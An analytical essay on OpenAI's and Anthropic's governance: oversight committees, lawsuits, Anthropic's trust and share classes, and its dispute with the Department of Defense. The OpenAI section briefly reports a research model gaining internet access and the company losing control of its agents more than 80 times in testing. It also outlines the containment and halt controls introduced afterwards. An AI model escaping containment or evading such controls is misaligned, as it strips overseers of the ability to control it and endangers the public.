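On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would adopt new safeguards and slow model training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. From 20 September to 1 October it paused again, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

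A pause that sets a company back is better evidence of good faith than a statement of values, but outsiders can't check how much this one set OpenAI back, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. We could infer more about the Foundation from the pause if the committee had ordered it or had set the conditions for ending it.

In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the controls OpenAI had since introduced. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI constantly uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must argue from evidence that a model is safe, and OpenAI reviews each model before employees may use it and again before release. OpenAI also began to let assessors from four outside organisations work inside the company, as *Our first phase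 of embedded assessments* explains.

These controls address much of what went wrong in July, particularly the lack of any check between research and release. But a company can withdraw measures it introduced voluntarily, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. The committee could make that harder by formally requiring the controls, since OpenAI would then need the committee's consent to drop them.

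### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena. On 16 November he sued both the PBC and the Foundation. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

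OpenAI objected that it was being singled out for a problem all the major AI developers had found. Its spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and had worked constructively with Bonta's office (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to businesses with no social mission. This probably makes his task easier, because he can concentrate on the danger to the public. To enforce the charitable purpose, he might have to show that particular directors neglected their duty to humanity, which would require evidence of what they knew. But if his strongest legal claims against OpenAI are ones he could bring against any company, OpenAI's special duty has so far added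 little to the public's protection in court.

The agreements should at least have kept California Attorney General Bonta well informed, since the memorandum promised quarterly meetings and timely information. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* nevertheless accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It also states that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then the memorandum had been in force for more than a year, so either the meetings did not cover the incidents or they left Bonta dissatisfied enough to sue.

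He did so despite strong reasons to stay on good terms with the company. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The suit is good evidence that an elected official will act against a valuable local employer, at least after an incident that made headlines around the world. It is weaker evidence that an official will act on the less public decisions that the memorandum was designed to cover.

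### What Musk v. Altman left open

Elon Musk had already tried to enforce OpenAI's mission himself. He claimed that its leaders had betrayed a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit he helped fund into a source of private wealth, and that Microsoft had helped them. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

The law sets time limits on lawsuits so that people don't have to defend decisions long after the event. The limit usually runs from when the person suing knew, or should have known, about the supposed wrong. Musk's case failed because he sued too late, so the result does not establish whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the charity.

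The verdict also leaves open how far a donor can enforce a charity's mission. Delaware normally gives donors no such right, so Musk had to argue that his gifts came with conditions. Another donor with a similar argument and a more recent complaint could still try to enforce the mission. The verdict did not decide the rights of the two attorneys general, who were not suing. Bonta had expressly reserved all his rights in the memorandum.

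Private enforcement has drawbacks even when it is timely. Musk runs a competing AI company, so he stood to gain from OpenAI's difficulties whether or not humanity benefited. Yet the public learned more about the safety committee from his failed lawsuit than from the agreements. Kolter described the delays because lawyers questioned him under oath, while the PBC had still not published its promised report months later.

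### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). It was still preparing to list in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares and does not depend on how much of the company it owns. Not For Private Gain have asked OpenAI to confirm that the powers attached to those shares, and the committee's contractual rights, will stay the same after a listing.

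The Foundation's ordinary shares could matter more once they trade publicly, because it could then easily sell some to pay for grants. It planned in March to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Each sale would leave it with fewer votes to cast if other shareholders tried to remove a director. If its stake fell from 26% to 10%, they would need about three-quarters of the votes it didn't hold, instead of nine-tenths. They could still remove only a third of the board in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements, but a director who wanted to keep her seat would have more reason to listen to other shareholders.

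Going public would also make OpenAI easier to sue. At a valuation of $500 billion, plaintiffs would together need $2 million of shares to enforce the directors' balancing duty, down from $10 billion. Investors could sue because they think the company is too cautious or not cautious enough, though on safety questions the directors could reply that their charter forbids them to consider profits. OpenAI would have to tell investors much more about its governance and its directors' interests, and it might have to publish the contract that defines the committee's powers.

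The Economic Security Project, whose Californian branch belongs to a coalition critical of the restructuring, wants Bonta to revisit the memorandum before OpenAI goes public. He can't rewrite it without OpenAI's consent, but OpenAI will want to list without an open dispute over its charitable assets. His bargaining position may be weaker afterwards, because pension funds and small savers would own part of the company and any new restriction on its business would cost them money too.

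## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and its certificate of incorporation commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly and for the long-term benefit of humanity. No charity controls it, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California can't supervise it as they supervise OpenAI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is responsible for protecting the company's mission. Its trustees choose most of the company's directors but do not run the company.

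### The design of 2023

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it explained, much as Bebchuk and Tallarita do, why boards put stockholders' financial interests first. It added that PBC status does not make directors accountable to the public. Anthropic responded by creating a stockholder with no financial interest in the company. It issued a special class of shares, Class T, which let the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The shares had very little financial value in 2023 and now have none.

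The fullest legal account is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article by Morley, Berger and Simmerman published on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. They were the outside lawyers who designed and drafted the trust for Anthropic, so they are reliable on what the documents contain but not neutral judges of how well the design will work.

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees must pursue a purpose rather than the interests of named beneficiaries. Their purpose is the same as the company's. A purpose trust has no beneficiary who can go to court, so Delaware allows the trust agreement to name people who can enforce it. Morley and colleagues list the enforcers of this trust as the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. If the trustees neglected humanity's interests, those entitled to sue them would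 therefore be the company they oversee and its investors. At Hershey, by contrast, the attorney general could act because the trust was a charity.

The trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and trustees now elect their own successors. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone. They can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose, but it may refuse to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The company must also warn them before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares.

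The trustees' powers are narrower than those of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. Anthropic expected the trustees to choose directors who would give managers good reasons to test models for catastrophic risks, even if a rival reached the market first as a result. It did not expect them to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It called the arrangement an experiment and did not yet recommend that other companies copy it.

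### Reaching a majority

The trust could initially elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years regardless of how much it raised. One milestone in the company's charter was raising a total of $6 billion, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 LessWrong post. By November of that year, Anthropic had raised about $13.7 billion. Directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority until April 2026.

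This delay drew the complaint that the trustees were slow to use their power. The company also had some control over the timetable, because the milestone depended on the board determining that Anthropic had raised the money. A trustee could reasonably reply that a hasty appointment does more harm than an empty seat, but the right to appoint a director does not protect the public while it goes unused.

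The trust's directors held a majority on Anthropic's seven-member board for about a month. In May one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left the trust with three directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, who served in the Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. The other three board members were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. As loops pointed out, Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

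That summer and autumn, Anthropic was preparing to give its founders control of most stockholder votes. There is no evidence that the trust's three directors objected, so a fourth might not have changed anything. Even so, the trust lacked its board majority while the company was deciding who would control it after the listing.

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they elect may also have one. Hastings holds a small number of Anthropic shares, and a charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more at the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Profits in such a fund go to charity, not to him. Liddell proposed to buy $3 million of shares. These interests are modest by the standards of American boards, but they bring back some of the incentive that Anthropic designed the trust to counter.

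### Five classes of share

The first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave the founders no special share. They added one in a later draft, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The table shows the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
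|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

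Amazon and Google are among the holders of Class N shares. These shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a partner can sell its stake but can't use it to influence elections. Anthropic has also put Class N shares equal to about 5% of the company into its Public Benefit Fund.

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, a company set up to hold it, in which each of the seven founders has one vote. A majority normally decides how to use the share, though some decisions need more votes. If every outside investor supports a proposal but four founders oppose it, those four can direct 50.1% of the votes against it and defeat it. Issuing more Class A shares would not help the investors, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1%.

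If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. So if one founder had left and the remaining six split evenly, the other stockholders would decide the outcome.

Before the listing, common stockholders elected two of the directors whom the trust does not elect, and preferred investors filled Razavi's seat. Under the prospectus, the Class F share carries votes in the election of every director except the trust's, so the founders can now fill all of those seats. On a board of seven, the trust would choose four directors and the founders could choose three. Under Delaware's default rule, the majority that can elect a director can also remove her, so investors could not protect a director whom the founders wanted to replace.

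Changing Anthropic's purpose requires a board proposal and a stockholder vote, so neither the founders nor the trust can easily do it alone. A full set of trust directors could refuse to make the proposal, and the founders could vote it down. This protects the purpose much more strongly than the PBC statute does, as long as the trust fills its seats and keeps its powers.

### The case for and against founder control

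Anthropic defended the new Class F share in its filing on the ground that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). The founders own too little of the company to control it with ordinary shares. Each has about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the listing and has promised to give away 80% of his or her equity. Without the Class F share, giving away this equity would have reduced their influence over the mission. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over that share.

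The arrangement protects Anthropic from a hostile bidder or impatient investors, the danger the company stressed in 2023. It protects much less against the founders themselves taking too much risk. They might do so to beat OpenAI or because they trust their own judgement too much. They also have money at stake. A founder's roughly 240 million shares are about 1.4% of the company, if the 5% in the Public Benefit Fund is a guide. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, those shares would be worth about $21 billion, and a founder who gave away 80% would still have more than $4 billion.

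Dividing the vote among seven people is safer than leaving it with one, as SpaceX did with Elon Musk. But all seven have senior jobs at Anthropic, some have known each other for more than a decade, and the five who could outvote the two Amodeis work under them.

Founder control also extended to the board's committees. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations and governance, but it exempts companies in which someone holds a controlling vote. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Narasimhan and Liddell, both directors chosen by the trust, make up a separate committee on safety and risk.

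### If the founders leave or the trust loses its share

The founders' control has no fixed end date. It starts to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic must then wait another 450 days before it takes back the Class F share without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. The founders could therefore keep their power for about 18 months after their number fell below three. Dissolving Founder LLC would also end their control.

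Once the Class F share is gone, Class A stockholders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board will also split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so a buyer who won every available seat at one annual meeting would control only about a third of the board. This staggering slows takeovers and also makes it harder for ordinary stockholders to replace directors. The trust keeps its right to elect a majority throughout, so it will become the most powerful body in Anthropic's governance when the founders leave.

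The Class T share has no expiry date, but the trust could lose it. Anthropic told investors that the company would remain bound by the provisions on its public benefit purpose even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have the ordinary duty to balance profit against other interests, but the trust could no longer replace them for neglecting it. If the share ceased to exist while the founders still held Class F, their 50.1% would presumably decide the election of the whole board.

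### Who can overrule the trustees

The trust's founding documents include a failsafe that lets a large majority of stockholders change or end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics call it a kill switch. Anthropic included it on the grounds that few people design a new institution correctly on the first try. Trustees and stockholders can also agree on changes, as trustees and directors could until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.

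The failsafe requires a majority that rises over time and was reported to be 85% before the listing. At that level, opponents with more than 15% of the votes could prevent stockholders from ending the trust's powers. Before the listing, each founder held between 3.6% and 3.7% of the Class A stock, or about 25% together. If the failsafe counted votes in those proportions, any five founders could have protected the trust with their combined 18% or more. The founders could not have removed it without the support of most other stockholders.

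When the Class F share is included, the founders have 61.3% of general votes, with 50.1% from that share and 11.2% from their own Class A stock. Outside investors could not reach 85% without them. To reach 85% themselves, the founders would need about three-fifths of the remaining votes.

The founders now appear to need less help than that to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees can overrule it together. That gives Class E, which looks like the least important share in the table, a central role. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Overruling the trustees seems to be one of the few matters on which employees can vote.

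If Mowshowitz is right, different people now have the power to overrule the trust. Before the listing, Gioino warned that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's mission. Outside investors now have little chance of removing the trust against the founders' wishes, but the founders may be able to remove it without the investors' support. That is a serious weakness in a body meant to check the company's management.

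There is a reasonable argument for an override of this kind. Fried and Reiter mainly fear a guardian whom nobody can correct, and employees who joined Anthropic because they worry about AI may be better than a hedge fund at judging whether a trustee is mistaken. Employees' votes could also restrain the founders, who would have to persuade their staff before acting. But staff own equity and depend on managers for their careers, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees quickly united behind a popular chief executive.

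Secrecy has made the trust's strength hard to judge from the beginning. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written before the listing, objected that stockholders could overrule the trustees on terms Anthropic had not disclosed. In October 2026 loops found no override in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, also not public, could have committed the trust to appoint directors in particular ways. Morley and colleagues had described the override in 2023, so Anthropic did not hide that it existed. But they did not say how large a supermajority it required, and a 70% threshold would create a very different trust from an 85% one.

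### Dismissing the chief executive

In November 2023, two months after Anthropic announced the trust, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent that weekend answering investors and clients who asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, even after it gained the right to appoint three of five directors.

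This was correct but incomplete, because the trustees can replace the directors they elected, and a majority of directors can dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought the company could face a crisis like OpenAI's.

If the trustees came to believe that Dario Amodei was misleading the board, they could ask their directors to act and replace any who refused. With all four of the trust's seats full, those directors could outvote the other three. With one seat empty, as it was for much of 2026, they would make up only half of the board's sitting members.

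The founders and employees could then try to overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had no vote on Altman's dismissal, so they had to threaten to resign. Anthropic's staff could oppose the trustees through a stockholder vote, which might be less damaging to the company but would be no easier for the trustees to resist. A board can dismiss someone in an afternoon, but a stockholder vote takes longer, so for a time it might be unclear which side had won.

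The company's suppliers would also matter. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, but they could still have influence. Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but its offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff did more to reverse the decision than a vote could have.

### Who can sue after the listing

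Going public made it much easier for Anthropic's stockholders to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the public benefit. While the company was unlisted, plaintiffs needed 2% of the shares, worth about $19 billion at investors' May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Now that it is listed, they need only $2 million of shares, so two hundred people with $10,000 of shares each could bring a case together.

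An advocacy group that thought Anthropic was neglecting safety could now buy enough shares to sue, and so could an investor who thought the company too cautious. Both would face the PBC statute's test for directors' decisions, which is generous to directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic has warned buyers that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Investors who bought shares after reading that warning will find it hard to argue that such a delay betrayed them.

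The $2 million threshold applies to suits over the directors' balancing duty, not to suits against the trustees. Stockholders who want to enforce the trust must instead meet the conditions in the trust agreement on the size of their stake and how long they have held it. The trustees, who choose most of the board, may therefore be harder to sue than the directors.

### What the trustees have done

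The trustees' known actions are mostly appointments. They have elected directors and replaced most of the original trustees. The original five included Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. Of the five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee in October 2026.

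Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust in the summer of 2026. The other trustees at the time were Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The physicist Christopher Stubbs, a former dean of science at Harvard, joined on 21 October. By late October, Cuéllar was no longer listed as a trustee and the fifth seat was empty.

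The trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Anthropic has consulted the trustees on changes to its safety policy and sent them reports on new models before release. These known actions don't show the trustees opposing management. The trustees may have changed decisions in private or agreed with all of them. Kolter has testified about delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, but nobody has given comparable testimony about Anthropic's trust.

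Anthropic's prospectus describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October had plenty of experience in public policy and national security, but none was known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

Trustees arguably do not need to be AI experts, because their main job is to choose and supervise directors, which requires good judgement about people and institutions. Bernanke has run a powerful institution during a crisis, and Stubbs is used to assessing technical evidence for the government. The trustees can also ask Anthropic for resources, which could pay for specialist advice. A trust made up only of AI researchers might have trouble finding members without friends, former colleagues or financial interests in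 the industry.

That reply is less convincing when the directors lack technical expertise. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee come from a drug company and from government and business. If managers told them that a model was safe to release, neither they nor the trustees would be well placed to notice a mistake in the evidence. Advisers could help, but only if someone recognised that the evidence needed checking. OpenAI's committee faces the same problem with incidents its managers do not report. At Anthropic, appointing an AI safety specialist to the trust's empty seat would be an easy way to reduce this problem.

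## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared the company a supply chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems. AI developers rarely risk so much money to keep a limit they set themselves. The refusal raises the question of what right a company that claims to act for the public has to turn down an elected government.

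### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

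In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

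In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February, giving a different kind of reason for each exclusion. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said today's models were too unreliable to control them. He objected to surveillance because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. Anthropic was therefore refusing some uses that Congress had not prohibited.

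A Pentagon spokesman had said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides disagreed less about any planned use than about who would decide on future uses.

### The government's response and its cost

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this covered Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power and also sell cloud services to the military.

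The formal notice that arrived on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Also on 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said he thought they were "very close here". The department nevertheless ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

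The $200 million agreement was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Spread over two years, it was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the company's annualised revenue of about $14 billion in February. Losing other customers was a larger danger. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company told Lin's court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

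Losses on that scale have not shown up in Anthropic's total sales. Particle News reported that the company's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by about the beginning of June. This does not show that defying the government cost little, because Lin had suspended the broadest measures on 26 March. The military business did shrink, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

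### Two courts and two statutes

The department had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It won in California on 27 August and lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, on 25 September.

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law the department relied on | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
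| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |
| Practical result | Blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott | Lets the department exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

The two rulings are compatible on Anthropic's motive. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. The court held that the 2018 law covers unreliable suppliers as well as malicious ones. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the government's motive, since Lin found that it wanted to make an example of a critic.

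The judges also drew different conclusions about how much control Anthropic had. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a defence system that relied on Claude might therefore fail when soldiers needed it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he pointed to tasks Claude had refused to perform for government users. Lin examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

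A later version could still arrive with hidden restrictions. No one has shown that Anthropic planned this, but customers cannot easily rule it out. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

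Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its own work, but the rest of the government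 can still use it.

### What OpenAI agreed

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI had reached an agreement in principle to supply the department, as Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's, but the contract permits use for "all lawful purposes", essentially the wording Anthropic had refused.

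The clause on weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In those cases, it bars OpenAI's system from directing weapons independently. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the department could not loosen the limit by changing them later. It also said that its models would run only in the cloud and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device.

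OpenAI's first version included less about surveillance. After widespread criticism, the company and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including through purchased personal data. The department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. The clause on purchased data addresses one of Amodei's main concerns. But because the ban covers only intentional surveillance, it does not address Anthropic's concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The Intercept (2026) thought OpenAI's muddled explanations that week raised further doubts about how far the company would go to please the government.

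OpenAI said the contract was stronger than Anthropic's original one because OpenAI would run its own safety software and involve security-cleared staff. It said it had also wanted to calm the conflict. It asked the department to offer every developer the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department gave OpenAI more ongoing technical control than Anthropic ever had. OpenAI says it can verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, whereas Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. This is hard to reconcile with the department's fear that a supplier might interfere with its models, and suggests that the department objected more to Anthropic's insistence on setting limits beyond the law.

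### Conviction or corporate form

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt compares OpenAI and Anthropic in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog. OpenAI had the more elaborate structure for protecting its mission but did not visibly resist the government. Anthropic had a less elaborate structure but a leader willing to risk the company, and it did resist. Goldblatt concludes that leadership conviction, rather than corporate form, made the difference.

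The public evidence mostly supports him on Anthropic. Amodei negotiated by email, met Hegseth and signed the refusal, which does not mention the board or the trustees. Directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not become a majority of the board until April, so the trustees could not have used them to force the decision in February. There is no public evidence that the trustees tried to influence it.

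The best sign that Anthropic's legal purpose mattered is its statement to Lin's court that giving up the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company in a lawsuit has reason to describe its motives this way, but the statement is consistent with what Amodei had said before the dispute. Anthropic's PBC status also gave its directors a defence if investors sued over lost revenue. That may have made the refusal easier without causing it.

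Anthropic's conviction is also hard to separate from its self-interest. It recruits people who worry about how others will use AI, and some might have left if it had given way, as Alex Turner left Google DeepMind. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their views did not stop OpenAI from signing, which supports Goldblatt's emphasis on leaders.

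Goldblatt's comparison is weaker on OpenAI, which claims to have protected the same limits by other means. It is also unclear whether a military contract counts as a safety decision that OpenAI's safety committee could block. If it does not, the contract did not test whether the committee is an effective safeguard.

Boards and trustees matter most as protectors of a company's mission when the chief executive wants to give way. At Anthropic, Amodei wanted to refuse, so neither the board nor the trustees had to overrule him. Minutes from February might show whether they would have done so if he had wanted to give way. Until such evidence appears, the public does not know whether anyone else would have defended the mission.

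### Corporate conscience and elected authority

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". There is a serious argument about democracy behind this accusation. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can dismiss Amodei. A company's claim to serve humanity does not answer this argument, because humanity never appointed it, and many of the people it claims to serve voted for the government it is refusing. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a more careful case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system on which missions depend.

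Anthropic's defenders answer that a supplier may decide what it will help to do. Catholic theologians urged the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case partly because they thought the company's position conformed with Catholic teaching, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The duties of a trustee also support the defenders' view. A solicitor who handed over a child's savings whenever someone powerful demanded them would be useless as a trustee, and few parties can put more pressure on an AI developer than its own government. A cabinet secretary also does not hold all the authority of an elected government. Congress decides what powers he has, and the judges disagree about whether it gave him this one.

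Refusing to take part in something is different from deciding whether anyone may do it. Anthropic's terms restricted only the use of Claude. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, and OpenAI's agreement soon proved him right. Amodei acknowledged that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. The government's policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons did not change. On these facts, Anthropic only refused to take part, so the charge that it seized a veto is wrong.

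That answer is less complete once the military depends on a product. A supplier that withdrew its model during an operation would be making a military decision, whatever its reasons. Anthropic reduced this danger by stating its limits in advance and offering to keep Claude available during a transition. But Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the terms. Even so, an officer who had to call would need the company's permission to proceed. A fixed exclusion intrudes less on command than a flexible one, because officers can plan around it.

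Amodei's view that surveillance law is out of date is a political judgement, and Congress is the right body to settle it for the country. Anthropic may still act on that view when it decides what to sell. It needs no public mandate to do so, since a company with no social mission could refuse a sale for the same reason. By the same logic, calling itself a trustee gives Anthropic no extra authority over anyone else's choices.

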